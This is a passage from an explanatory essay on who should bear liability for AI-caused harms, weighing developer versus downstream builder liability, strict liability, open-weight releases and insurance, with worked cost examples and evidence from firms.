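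Abraham and Sharkey would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use and the harm, rather than one rule for all AI. Mostly, this would require little change to existing law. Their approach is sensible, because a chatbot that defames someone and a car that hits someone raise different problems. But a developer whose model goes into both products would find it harder to predict its liability, and both bargaining and insurance depend on that prediction. Abraham and Sharkey regard it as an open question whether tort law can manage so many rules for what looks like one subject.

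### The case against making developers pay

The first cost of upstream liability is higher prices, because the developer will pass on what it expects to pay. Customers may then be buying protection they already have. A patient with health insurance, for example, would also pay for the developer's insurance against the same hospital bill through the price of the product. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that broad strict liability could leave people worse off if the extra insurance costs more than the added safety is worth. That objection seems fair against a rule covering every AI harm, but weak in the example above, where $200,000 of prevention saves $1 million.

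*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) would limit strict liability to cases where, among other conditions, someone can reduce the remaining risk and someone can insure it. AI that gives financial advice does not meet these conditions, since a market crash hits many customers at once and the adviser can't prevent it.

Developers might also stop releasing weights. A developer that sells access can install a repair for all its customers and recover the cost from them. One that has published its weights can do neither, yet it might face claims over thousands of applications it has never heard of. It would be fairer to hold open developers responsible for faults they could have found before release, but not for what others changed later, because a fault in the original weights may be cheapest to fix before release.

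*The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes*, from the free-market think tank AEI, warns that heavier penalties for using AI would deter adoption and favour well-resourced firms over start-ups. The warning is about penalties for users, but large developers would also absorb a lawsuit more easily than small ones.

Finally, a builder that never pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Suppose each of the 100 builders could spend $500 to add a check for other medicines, preventing a further $3,000 in expected losses. If the developer bears every loss, the builders may skip the check, which would save them $50,000 in total but leave $300,000 in expected losses unprevented.

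Sharing the losses would help. If the developer and the builders each bore half, the developer would still spend $200,000 to avoid its $500,000 share of the original loss. Each builder would add the $500 check, which saves it $1,500, but not the $6,000 protection that the developer's repair makes unnecessary. An equal split won't always work this well. If the repair cost $600,000, it would still be cheaper than the builders' $800,000, but the developer wouldn't spend that much to avoid a $500,000 share.

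### Evidence from real firms

The game-theoretic papers offer proofs and simulations, not measurements of what firms spend. Evidence from real firms is more indirect, but some of it fits their results. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed mostly expected someone else in the chain to prevent harm. Many of Amazon's customers took years to switch to its safer metadata service, whereas the builders in the example all buy protection as soon as it pays. Their delay is a reason to put more of the duty upstream, even where each customer's own fix is cheap. Moonshot's public test of model hosts suggests that checking matters, since several hosts reported fixing faults once customers could compare their scores.

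Laufer and colleagues suggest that some companies may openly ask for regulation partly because a binding promise is valuable to them. OpenAI, for example, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. But a large company might also welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so the request doesn't show which motive OpenAI had.

In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on research into new products, and only very high costs with less. This counts against the claim that any liability stifles innovation. But the study is a poor guide to how developers of free models would react, since the manufacturers could raise their prices to cover the cost.
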